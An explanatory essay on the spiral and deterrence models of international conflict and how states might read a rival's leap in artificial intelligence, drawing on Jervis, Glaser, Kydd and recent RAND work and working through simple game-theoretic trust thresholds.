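# Spiral and deterrence models of how states read a rival's technological leap

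## The two models and what each predicts after a technological leap

The spiral model and the deterrence model are two theories in international politics of how states come into conflict. In the spiral model, a state takes measures to defend itself, these frighten a rival that seeks only security, and each side's response makes the other more hostile. In the deterrence model, a state holds back or makes concessions, an expansionist rival concludes that it is weak, and the rival demands or takes more. (The deterrence model is distinct from nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate.) Scholars developed both models with the world wars and the Cold War in mind. The same disagreement now appears in debates over how China and the United States should respond to each other's advances in artificial intelligence.

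A single advance can support both readings. In the early 2000s the administration of George W. Bush justified its missile defences as protection against a small attack from a state such as Iran or North Korea. According to *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler 2008), Russian and Chinese planners saw that the United States could also strike first with nuclear missiles and use the shield to intercept any retaliation. Suppose a planner in Moscow accepts the American explanation and does nothing. Russia is then exposed if the explanation is false. Ordering more missiles would guard against that risk, but if the explanation was true, it would give Washington a new reason to fear Russia.

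This predicament is an instance of the security dilemma, in which measures that make one state safer make others less safe, whatever its intentions. John Herz named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), arguing that groups with no authority above them gather power to be safe from one another and so push the others to prepare for the worst. The historian Herbert Butterfield described a similar idea in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), tracing great conflicts to a predicament between two sides that were each half right.

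### The models as Jervis and Van Evera set them out

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, compared the two models in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In a passage quoted in Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, he wrote that deterrers worry about aggressors who underestimate the defenders' resolve, while spiral theorists expect each side to overestimate the other's hostility. The spiral model assumes a security-seeking rival that would prefer mutual restraint to gaining an advantage over a restrained opponent, and the deterrence model assumes an expansionist rival that would exploit restraint even if it felt safe. The same person can therefore apply the spiral model to one country and the deterrence model to another without contradiction. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) concludes that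 the heated argument between the two camps is mostly about what particular states want.

Stephen Van Evera tightened the definitions in a course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, and added the word "model" to what Jervis had called only "deterrence". His spiral model contains one misperception, that threatening or punishing a state will make it behave better. When state A threatens or punishes state B, B behaves worse. A concludes that the punishment was too mild and increases it, B grows more belligerent, and two states with minor differences can end up at war.

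The deterrence model contains two misperceptions, one on each side. State A appeases state B, wrongly expecting better behaviour in return. B believes that its own pressure produced the concession, so it applies more. Eventually A changes course and warns B to stop, but B remembers the earlier concessions, wrongly dismisses the warning and goes too far. On this account, there is no war without B's mistake, though A may still be badly off. If B is right that A will never resist, A keeps losing ground.

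Van Evera gives three reasons why governments fall into the spiral. Leaders play down their own aggressiveness, blame it on circumstances, and assume that the other side knows this. Schoolbooks and speeches leave out the injuries a country has done to others, so foreign complaints look like malice. And leaders often expect a threatened state to give in when it is more likely to resist. Butterfield had already identified the first reason. In a passage that E-International Relations reprints, he observed that a government knows it means no harm and forgets that its rival "cannot see the inside of your mind".

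Jervis reports an unusually clear example from Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson. Perle said that if the United States was in doubt about Soviet intentions, it should build up its arms, because it would need them if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would only have wasted money if it was peaceful. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that the buildup would frighten a peaceful Soviet Union. Secretary of State Dean Acheson reasoned in much the same way in 1950, when American troops in Korea were approaching the Yalu River on the Chinese border. He said China would not intervene because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders were still sure it had no cause for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

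A spiral can also occur without a mistake of this kind. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera describes a state that knows its measures threaten others and expects them to respond, but sees no other way to be safe. He prefers to call these "security dilemma" conflicts and to reserve "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) uses "spiral model" more broadly, treating the security dilemma as its rational foundation. The broader usage is more practical for technology, because a government that has misjudged its rival and one that sees the danger but has no safer option both build, and they look the same from outside. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because better information about the rival can help the first government but will do little for the second.

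### When the choice between firmness and restraint matters

Van Evera treats the policy question as a choice between threats ("sticks") and inducements ("carrots"), and he sets out four possible situations:

- Both threats and inducements work.
- Neither works, and both make the other side behave worse.
- Inducements work, while threats make things worse. This is the situation in the spiral model.
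- Threats work, while inducements make things worse. This is the situation in the deterrence model.

The choice of policy determines the outcome only when one policy would succeed and the other would backfire, a situation the MIT OpenCourseWare handout treats as common. If both would work, a government that picks the less suitable one ends up only slightly worse off, and if neither would work, it has no good option.

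Sometimes neither restraint nor threats can prevent a conflict, and people who argue from history tend to forget this. An arms race that follows a build-up does not prove that restraint would have prevented it, nor does the failure of restraint prove that a threat would have succeeded. Nazi Germany, the standard example for the deterrence model, fits it poorly for this reason. Jervis argues that the appeasers misread Hitler completely, but that their opponents failed to see that only war could stop him. Britain, France and Germany all preferred fighting to the concessions that peace would have required, so war would have come even if they had understood one another. Had Britain and France understood Hitler, they would have fought earlier and might have won quickly. This is a good argument for firmness, but it does not show that firmness keeps the peace. Jervis is less certain either way about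 1914, the standard example for the spiral model. He thinks that governments may have judged one another's intentions fairly accurately before the war.

If two states each feel safe only with a larger army than the other, no agreement can satisfy them both, even if both want only security. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, calls this a "deep" security dilemma and warns that conciliating a state with such needs would be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. One of his examples is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. He writes that the United States could have done more to calm Soviet fears of the monopoly, but he cannot imagine any reasonable effort that would have persuaded Stalin to do without the bomb.

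### Why a leap is hard to read

A technological leap is a sudden advance by one state or its firms that rivals believe could shift military or economic power. Other states can respond with a build-up, which increases their own capability or reduces the rival's. Export controls count as a build-up because they reduce the rival's capability. States can also respond with restraint, by forgoing a build-up they could have carried out or relaxing a measure already in force. A government that does nothing because it lacks money or engineers is not showing restraint, and its inaction is not evidence for either model.

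Jervis and Van Evera wrote mainly about threats, demands and concessions. An army gathering on a border threatens a particular country, and a state that issues an ultimatum says what it wants. A technological leap is a capability that its owner has not yet used, so rivals have very little behavior from which to infer the owner's intentions. Many fall back on the rule that Booth and Wheeler quote from the political scientist Barry Posen: states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible".

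The deterrence model would also have to work differently after a leap. In Van Evera's version, the appeased state grows bolder because it thinks its pressure extracted a concession. But a state that has made a leap may have demanded nothing, so if its rival holds back, it has no concession to take credit for and may not even notice the restraint. Restraint could still be dangerous because it leaves the leading state further ahead and able to use that lead later. That danger comes from relative strength, however, and would exist even if neither side misread the other. Evidence that restraint let a rival get ahead therefore does not by itself show that restraint emboldened it.

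The uses of a new technology are also unsettled. Even with familiar weapons, strategists doubt that anyone can separate the defensive from the offensive, because a shield helps an attacker who also carries a sword. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference in the early 1930s asked what was not a weapon in the wrong hands. The inventors of a new technology may not know what it will be good for, which makes even their sincere assurances about its purpose less reliable. How bad this problem gets depends partly on the offence–defence balance (how much easier it is to attack than to defend) and on distinguishability (whether observers can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones).

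The state may not have planned the leap. Firms develop technology to win customers and scientists pursue research results, so a foreign ministry can learn of an advance at about the same time as its rivals. Other states are likely to underrate this possibility. According to Domsalla, Jervis found in 1976 that decision-makers commonly see the behaviour of others as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is, and that they overrate foreign leaders' power to impose their wishes on their own governments. They can therefore mistake a commercial product for the first step of a national strategy. The government may still adopt the product later, in which case rivals would be right to suspect how it is used, even though the state did not plan its development.

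Finally, a rival's leap can lead a government, within months, to expect its military position to get worse. Jervis argues that a country is especially likely to strike when it has this expectation, believes that it can win now, and sees little chance of a diplomatic settlement. He attributes the decisions of Austria and Germany in 1914 largely to a belief that events were moving against them. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although its army put the chance of victory at even. Booth and Wheeler divide the security dilemma into a dilemma of interpretation (what is the other side up to?) and a dilemma of response (what should we do about it?), and in their scheme a government logically settles the interpretation first. A government that thinks it is running out of time to act may have to choose a response before it has worked out what its rival is doing.

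### Four questions to put to a case

The models differ on four questions. In each, "the rival" is the state facing the other side's build-up or restraint.

| Question | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the rival security-seeking or expansionist? | Security-seeking. | Expansionist. |
| Did build-up raise its fear and effort? | Yes. The rival grew more afraid, worked harder and became more hostile. | It may have raised effort for a time, but it convinced the rival that pressing further would cost too much, and the rival became more cautious. |
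| Did restraint lower them, or invite more? | It lowered them, and the rival held back in turn. | It invited more. The rival took restraint for weakness and pressed harder. |
| Do private records show fear or a sense of opportunity? | Fear of attack or of falling behind, and regret about the contest. | Talk of the other side's weakness and of what it might now be possible to gain. |

A judgment about a state's motives has to rest on evidence other than the arms race under study, or the argument is circular. A desire for gain is also not enough to make a state expansionist. Jervis points out that almost every state will improve its position when the likely losses and risks are minimal, and he counts as aggressive only those states willing to make strenuous and dangerous efforts to expand.

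Judging the effect of a build-up requires some idea of what the rival would have done without it. Some historians explain Cold War policy mainly by domestic politics, such as party competition in Washington and struggles inside the Politburo in Moscow. A weapons programme driven by domestic politics would go ahead at much the same pace whatever the other side did, and neither model would describe it well.

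Another difficulty is that restraint may go unnoticed, because cooperative acts are less dramatic than threatening ones and can pass for non-events. American statesmen drew few inferences from Soviet willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty in 1955, and Jervis adds that the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impact. A rival that does not return a gesture may have missed or distrusted it, so its silence alone does not support the deterrence model. Support would require evidence that the rival saw the restraint and pushed further because of it.

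### Both models predict a build-up

It is hard to prove which model fits a rival, mainly because a build-up is consistent with both. The rival may be arming because it expects an attack or because it wants the means to get its way. If another state responds and the rival then speeds up, a believer in the spiral model will attribute the change to fear, while a believer in the deterrence model will attribute it to expansionist aims that need a firmer response.

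A long exchange of hostile moves does not show which model applies either. Conflict between the United States and Japan grew steadily through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Although this looks like a spiral, Jervis does not apply the spiral model to it because, he argues, the exchange mostly revealed an existing conflict: Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than accept that dominance. Historians have disagreed in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet called it a war that nobody wanted, which grew out of an insignificant quarrel as Britain and France countered each other's moves. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the start.

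Jervis argues that behaviour alone cannot reveal a security dilemma, because if it could, governments would recognise when they were in one and try to cope with it. He therefore says scholars should look in the archives. If a security dilemma was at work, the records should show that leaders saw their own conduct as defensive, regretted the strife and welcomed measures to stabilise the situation. They should also show that leaders were kept from a settlement more by fear that the other side would exploit it than by the actual disagreements.

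Private records have sometimes changed the reading of a case. When North Korea attacked the South in 1950, Western leaders took it as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. Later evidence indicated that he authorised the invasion only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist, which makes him more cautious than they had thought and brings the episode closer to the deterrence model. In the other direction, the historian Robert Seton-Watson thought that Disraeli's government in Britain had greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions, and that the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the most confirmed Russophobe in the cabinet.

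But the same record can support both models. In Jervis's example, the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 look at first like a defensive response to worries about the safety of Cuba and the Soviet Union. Scholars then found evidence that Khrushchev wanted them to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, an offensive motive. Yet Berlin mattered so much to him largely for defensive reasons: he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West Germany and prop up the East German regime. None of these explanations is false, so the choice of model depends on how far back one traces the motive.

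Archives on a recent leap are usually unavailable, and public statements are poor substitutes because leaders make them partly to influence the rival. In a 1976 passage that Domsalla quotes, Jervis advised people debating policy to ask what behaviour by the adversary they would accept as evidence against their own interpretation. He also advised them to work out how the adversary would respond if that interpretation was wrong.

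## Conditions that decide which model applies

A government can seldom be sure what its rival wants, but it can know a good deal about geography, weapons and relative strength. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked how such conditions make conflict more or less likely between states that want only security. One condition is how badly a state would be hurt if it trusted a rival that then cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear and still stop it. Austria had strong neighbours and would be in grave danger if it waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in the affairs of other states.

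The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was also about whether the country could survive a rival's lead. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to do so, while advocates expected catastrophe if the Russians built the bomb first. The two sides could have held these views even if they had agreed entirely about Soviet intentions.

### Jervis's four worlds

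Jervis splits the offence–defence balance, the relative ease of attack and defence, into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If fifty cents is enough and the rival spends an extra $100 million, the state needs to add only $50 million. If the rival responds at the same rate, it adds $25 million, and the increases keep shrinking, bringing the total to about $200 million. If it takes two dollars to offset one, the responses grow to $200 million, $400 million and $800 million, and only exhaustion or agreement stops them.

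The second question is whether a state does better to strike first or to wait, given the forces it already has. If striking first is better, two states that both want peace can still fight in a crisis, because each fears that the other is about to attack.

Governments act on what they believe about the balance between offence and defence, and they can be badly wrong. Before 1914, they expected the next war to be as quick and easy as Bismarck's, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if leaders had understood this, even Germany, with enemies on both sides, could have secured itself with strong defences. By the 1930s Britain and France had learned this and saw little danger in a relaxed military posture. That would have suited a Germany that sought only security, but Hitler's Germany looked for a way around the stalemate and developed the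 Blitzkrieg. A defensive advantage makes restraint safer, but it also gives an expansionist state a reason to look for technology or tactics that will end that advantage.

Jervis's other variable is distinguishability, or whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. For Jervis, a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory. Fortifications fit this description, as did Russia's choice of a different railway gauge. Mobile weapons are harder to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive, to protect the battlefield from the air. When the difference is clear, security-seeking states can recognise one another and get some warning when another state prepares to attack. Even then, a security-seeking state may want offensive weapons because defence costs too much, or because it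 might have to retake lost ground or help an ally.

Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds, and Jervis describes a nuclear version of each. In the nuclear versions, the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive" reverse. If both sides can retaliate after absorbing an attack, neither dares to start a war, so a missile that is good only for retaliation counts as defensive. Anything that would protect a state's own cities from retaliation counts as offensive, because it would free that state to attack.

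| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Vulnerable land-based missiles carrying several warheads each. Both sides gain by firing first. | Well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each. An attacker would use up more missiles than it destroyed. |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | Missile submarines, where anti-submarine weapons work well. A state can show restraint by not threatening the other side's submarines. | Missile submarines that neither side can reliably find. Each can build more without threatening the other's. |

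In the top-left world, a security-seeking state has to arm exactly as an aggressor would, so other states can't infer its motives from its weapons, and the dangers the spiral model describes are greatest. Jervis thinks most of history has been closer to the top-right world, where the kind of weapons a state buys is still no guide to its motives, but the amount it spends is some evidence. He warns against giving this evidence too much weight, because a heavily armed state may be frightened and might disarm if others conciliated it. In the bottom-right world, a state that buys offensive weapons reveals its aggressive aims, so a government can apply the deterrence model with much less risk of a mistake.

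### Rivals that are both greedy and insecure

Jervis's variables determine how harmful it is to misjudge a rival, but they don't identify the rival's motives. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) reworked the motives by asking separately whether a rival is greedy and whether it is insecure, rather than classing it as either security-seeking or expansionist. (He prefers "greedy" because "expansionist" also describes states that want territory only to protect themselves.) The answers give four types, and the original models overlook the one that is both greedy and insecure. Each trait is also a matter of degree, so a rival can be mildly greedy and very insecure.

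He next considers how a military policy can change both how threatened the rival feels and how resolute it believes the defender to be. An offensive doctrine may demonstrate resolve but also cause fear, while an arms reduction may calm the rival but also make it doubt that the defender would fight. The deterrence model can leave out the effect on fear because it assumes the rival already knows the defender has no aggressive aims. The spiral model can largely leave out the effect on perceived resolve because it assumes that backing down on one issue has little connection to standing firm on another.

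A state may want a neighbour's province for prestige and also fear encirclement. Threats may persuade it that seizing the province would do it more harm than good, but they also make the encirclement look more real, and it may then decide it needs the province for defence too. According to Glaser, insecure states also compromise less, take more confrontational positions in crises and have more reason to attack before their situation gets worse. Concessions would ease the state's fear but might persuade it that it could get the province after all.

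Glaser proposes forces that defend well but threaten little, which a state can build without waiting for an arms control agreement. He points out that a purely defensive policy has most of the key features of a cooperative one, since it leaves the rival no less safe, but it also offers nothing that looks like a concession. The same policy can suit a government that does not know which type of rival it faces, as is usual after a technological leap.

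This remedy works only where defence is affordable and distinguishable from offence, the conditions Jervis set out. Otherwise, the government has to decide which mistake it would rather risk, a choice that Andrew Kydd later analysed with game theory. Glaser argues that even then, a rival is more likely to infer hostile aims from offensive forces the defender could have done without than from those it plainly needed.

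Glaser also questions the assumption that a government responds to another state's policy by learning from it. A foreign build-up may shift power from moderates to hardliners without changing any official's opinion. A rival's fear can also start at home. Glaser cites the historian Raymond Garthoff's finding that American supporters of MIRVs (missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads) exaggerated Soviet progress with the same technology to strengthen their case. Soviet reassurance could have done little to reduce a fear created by lobbying in Washington.

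Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024) applies the distinction to China and Russia. He notes that the standard prescription for greedy states includes political and economic policies that weaken them. Such policies are hard to reconcile with a defensive strategy because they work by making the rival worse off.

### What a concession tells the other side

Van Evera's handout on MIT OpenCourseWare adds four conditions, mostly about how a rival will interpret a concession. The first is whether an aggressor knows it is an aggressor. If it does, it will assume everyone else knows too and will take any concession as weakness. But some aggressors, which he calls "neurotic Wilhelmine states", forget each act of aggression as soon as they commit it. Conciliation may be safer with these states, because they will see a threat as unprovoked.

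The second condition is whether the rival's claims are legitimate. Giving way to an illegitimate claim sets a wider precedent and suggests a wider weakness. The rival's own opinion matters here too, because a state that sincerely believes in a bad claim may react angrily to refusal. The third condition is the rival's strength. Strong states are more dangerous to appease because they are more likely to conclude that their threats won the concession. The fourth condition is whether the concession adds to the rival's power. If it does, a state with modest aims may adopt larger ones once it can pursue them.

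The first two conditions are hard to apply to a leap that comes with no demands. The fourth fits AI closely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI systems already help to engineer their successors, so a state can use its lead to extend that lead. A government that gives up ground may therefore lose more than the present gap suggests.

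### The objection that neither model is needed

If a lead can grow like this, a state may have reason to act even against a rival whose intentions it understands. Suppose a declining state correctly believes that its rival wants only security. The rival will still be much stronger in a few years, perhaps under different leaders, and as Jervis notes, no government can bind its successors to its own peaceful intentions. The declining state may therefore strike now, or at least race. Neither model explains such a conflict, because the spiral model blames conflict on punishing a state that wants only security, and the deterrence model blames it on making concessions to an aggressor.

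Part of the reply is that a declining state must still estimate whether its rival's future leaders would be security-seeking or expansionist, because decline is frightening to the extent that the stronger rival might later exploit it. Most states do not attack every neighbour that is growing faster than they are. Glaser counts the pull towards preventive war as an effect of insecurity, which places it inside the broad version of the spiral model. The objection is a bigger problem for Van Evera's narrower version, in which conflict comes from misperception.

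This reply weakens as the expected loss grows. If a state could lose its independence by falling behind, even a one-in-twenty chance that the rival's future government would exploit its lead might justify drastic action. But a preventive attack also has to work, and there is now a debate about whether one would in the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

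*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, sets out a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive attack and applies it to AGI. It considers two temptations for a state: to secure the advantages of AGI for itself and to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI summarised the paper as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

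Others doubt that an attack would achieve much. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, which it called mutual assured AI malfunction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, replies that the threat is not credible. It argues that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They make an exception for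 a rival whose AI is visibly improving itself at great speed.

The case for racing is harder to dismiss, because building faster does not invite nuclear retaliation, but it can still rest on an incomplete list of options. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would. The memorandum recommended building because a Russian line alone would leave Britain much worse off, while two lines would cancel each other out, though at considerable expense.

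### Does AI favour attack?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, collects papers by six specialists. They disagree about whether AI will favour the attacker, and about whether its actual effects or people's beliefs about it pose the greater danger.

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that nuclear deterrence will survive. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden weapons at almost the same moment, in an operation it could never test. Fearon gives no probability, but if an attack needed a thousand independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would work only about 37 per cent of the time. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its command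 systems from outside networks or choose its tactics at random. Near-perfect missile defence would also fail if the other side could deliver bombs some other way. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences.

Fearon expects AI to favour the defence in conventional war as well, because attackers have to cross open ground, which better targeting makes more dangerous. AI-assisted hacking could even make war less likely if both sides had it, since neither could trust its own systems to carry out a complex operation. He allows that one side might become able to find all of its opponent's intrusions while disabling the opponent's communications. He did not know whether this was realistic, though Anthropic's cyber-capable model Mythos has since made the question less hypothetical. He adds that a state that got better targeting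 first might seize territory in some contexts, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is more worried about what governments will believe. If a government thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent, he writes, it could feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information. The Cold War rivals had years to develop concepts such as mutually assured destruction and set up channels for talking to each other. With AI, he argues, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months.

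The two arguments are compatible. Fearon is mostly describing what AI could do, and Europe before 1914 shows that governments may act on a different estimate. Fearon himself thinks that a crisis in which each side fears a first strike is more likely than a planned attack. AI makes misjudgment easier because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and current methods of measuring its abilities are imprecise. Two governments can see the same leap and disagree about who is ahead. Karl Mueller of RAND, whose paper also stresses beliefs, therefore advises a country leading the race not to oversell AGI's military potential. He concedes that the American government has little influence on these beliefs compared with companies that exaggerate to attract investment.

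Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, considers the period before AGI arrives the most dangerous, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She therefore argues that faster development could be safer if it were open enough for others to follow, and that AGI could later help governments forecast how a crisis would unfold. Her argument depends heavily on that openness, but she acknowledges that a state that discloses its progress may put itself at a disadvantage if its rival does not, and Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy. Faster development without openness would shorten the uncertain period but leave governments with less information during it.

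### General-purpose technology and distinguishability

The disagreement about attack and defence may take years to settle, but the evidence on distinguishability is already fairly clear and unfavourable. Arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in what they call a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look almost identical and are spread throughout the economy. To verify a limit, inspectors would need access to code, data and deployment methods, which would also expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspections posed less of a problem because a visit to a power plant revealed little about a country's conventional forces.

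AI also makes it harder to tell military from civilian uses of other technologies. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a self-navigating cargo ship. With missile launchers on board and no need for crew quarters, it could serve as a warship while looking like any other freighter. A network of crop-monitoring drones could, with small changes, carry out reconnaissance or strikes. Such conversions might take hours, when they once took months.

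When a technology is general-purpose, governments lose one of the clues that Jervis thought they relied on. He observed that a new transport link alarms other states more if it has no commercial value, because its owner can then want it only for military reasons. A large data centre always has a possible commercial purpose, so rivals cannot infer from its construction that a state intends to attack, or from its commercial success that it does not. In Glaser's terms, rivals will struggle to tell whether the owner needed a capability for defence or could have done without it.

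Vaynman and Volpe think that governments and companies could deliberately make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Long-range missiles and space rockets looked alike in the 1960s. Then the superpowers put their missiles in hardened silos and kept their space rockets above ground, and by the 1970s observers could tell them apart. The leading AI powers might likewise require military systems to carry digital watermarks or run on separate hardware. This would help observers identify military AI, but Jervis's distinction is between offence and defence, and a system identified as military could still serve either.

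If Fearon is right about the offence-defence balance, AI belongs in the world Jervis describes where defence has the advantage but states cannot tell each other's offensive weapons from defensive ones. Security-seeking states there have time to respond slowly. If leaders come to believe that AI will soon allow a disarming strike, they will behave as if offence had the advantage. In both cases the usual evidence about motives is poor, which strengthens the case for Glaser's advice to prepare a defence without adding to the rival's fear.

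Mueller lists defensive measures such as hardening and duplicating facilities, and getting better at identifying who is behind a covert attack. Most of these provide little offensive power that could alarm a rival, but they can be expensive, and protecting some sites may achieve little if the attacker can choose others. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds its strategy around resilience, arguing that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of either winning the race or slowing it down. The strategy also includes capabilities to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which the adversary would find harder to recognise as defensive than a second data centre or a backup power supply.

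## What game theory shows about fear and exploitation

Glaser's remedy, a defence that threatens nobody, does not help a government that can answer a leap only by building or by holding back. That government has to decide how far to trust its rival, meaning how likely it thinks the rival is to be security-seeking. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. By giving each outcome a number, an analyst can use it to calculate how much trust the government needs to justify restraint, and which numbers most affect the answer.

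### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose a security-seeking state gets 2 if both sides hold back, 1 if it arms alone, 0 if both arm, and −1 if it holds back while its rival arms. Expansionist rivals always arm, and security-seeking rivals are assumed to hold back. The state's trust, t, is the probability it assigns to its rival being security-seeking. Holding back is then worth 2t − (1 − t), or 3t − 1, on average. Arming is worth t on average, because it yields 1 if the rival holds back and 0 if the rival arms. Holding back is therefore at least as good as arming when t is at least 1/2.

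If the rival's leap raises the loss from being exploited from 1 to 4, restraint is worth 2t − 4(1 − t), or 6t − 4, and is the better choice only when trust is at least 4/5. A state with trust of 0.6 would have held back before the leap but will arm after it, although it has learned nothing about what its rival wants. If the loss rises to 9, the threshold becomes 9/10.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive the same kind of threshold for any payoffs of this shape and point out that peace needs trust on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that one state is harmless, but that state doubts the other. It arms, and the other state, expecting this, arms too. After a leap, the leader may still need trust of only 1/2. But if it knows that the state behind it now needs 4/5 and has less, it should expect that state to arm, and its best response is to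 arm too. Even high trust on both sides does not guarantee restraint, because a state that expects the other to arm, for whatever reason, is better off arming.

So far both sides have chosen at the same time. If one state moves first and its rival can see what it did, arming is worth 0 to it, because the rival will arm in reply. Restraint then only has to be worth more than that, and the trust thresholds fall to 1/3 before the leap and 2/3 after it. A state with trust of 0.7 would therefore hold back after a leap only if its rival could see its restraint.

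### Suspicion without bias

Van Evera put much of the blame for spirals on mistakes, such as leaders forgetting how threatening they look. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) showed that a build-up can raise suspicion even between governments that make no such mistakes.

The state with trust of 0.6 now sees its rival build. Expansionists always build, and security-seeking states build half the time because some of them are frightened. Out of 100 possible rivals, 60 want only security and 30 of those build, as do all 40 expansionists. So 30 of the 70 builders are security-seeking, and trust falls to 30/70, or about 0.43. That is under 1/2, so the state will now arm even if it would lose only 1 by being exploited. If the rival was one of the frightened 30, a spiral has begun although neither government has reasoned badly.

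How far trust falls depends on how often security-seeking states would also build. Trust drops to 0.13 if only one in ten of them would have, and stays at 0.6 if all of them would have. Commercial firms in a peaceful country would also try to build better AI, so a leap alone should change a careful government's opinion of its rival very little, however much more dangerous it makes a misjudgment.

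In Kydd's full model, a state is unsure what its rival wants and what its rival thinks of it. Each side gathers private intelligence about the other, some of it wrong, so some security-seeking states are trusting and others fearful. The model has several equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone). In one, fearful states build arms, as greedy states do, and suspicion grows. A trusting state can still show that it only wants security by not building. In another, fearful states also refrain from building. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which racing and war are expensive, are especially likely to refrain from building as a signal of benign intentions.

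### Why the first step must be neither too small nor too large

A greedy state can also hold back if it gives up little by doing so and gains trust. Kydd noted in the 1997 article that a concession with no military value is just talk, and that a persuasive one must carry moderate risk. He built a theory of reassurance on this point. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

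Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, who also tested the theory in a laboratory, set out a version with the same payoffs as the example above. There are two rounds. In each, both states choose at once whether to hold back or arm, and after the first they see each other's choice and revise their trust. The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a weight that represents its stakes. The expansionist gets 2 from exploiting a restrained rival and 1 from mutual restraint, so it always arms in the last round. In the first it may pretend. The outcome depends on the stakes and on how much trust there is at the start:

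| Starting trust | First-round stakes | What happens in the first round | What happens in the second round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Low | Everyone holds back. | Security-seeking states hold back and expansionists exploit them. |
| Low | High | Everyone arms. | Everyone arms. |
| Low | Low | Security-seeking states hold back, and expansionists sometimes do. | A security-seeking state that saw restraint sometimes risks it again, and an expansionist may exploit it. |
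| Low | Middling | Security-seeking states hold back and expansionists arm. | Security-seeking states recognise one another and hold back. |

(There is a further equilibrium in which everyone arms in both rounds at any level of trust. Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to do better.)

Restraint is a fully reliable costly signal only when the stakes are moderate. Such a signal is an act that an expansionist would lose too much by imitating. In the example, trust after the build-up, *t*, is 3/7, or about 0.43, and *a* is the weight of the first round relative to the second. An expansionist that arms at once expects 2*at* in the first round and nothing in the second, because its rival will be on guard. If it pretends to be peaceful, it expects *a*(2*t* − 1) now and 2*t* later, so it stops pretending once *a* reaches 2*t*, or about 0.86. A security-seeking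 state that holds back expects *a*(3*t* − 1) now and 2*t* later, compared with *at* if it arms and its rival takes it for an expansionist. Holding back is worth the risk as long as *a* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), which is 6. The first step can therefore work if its stakes are between 0.86 and 6 times those of the second.

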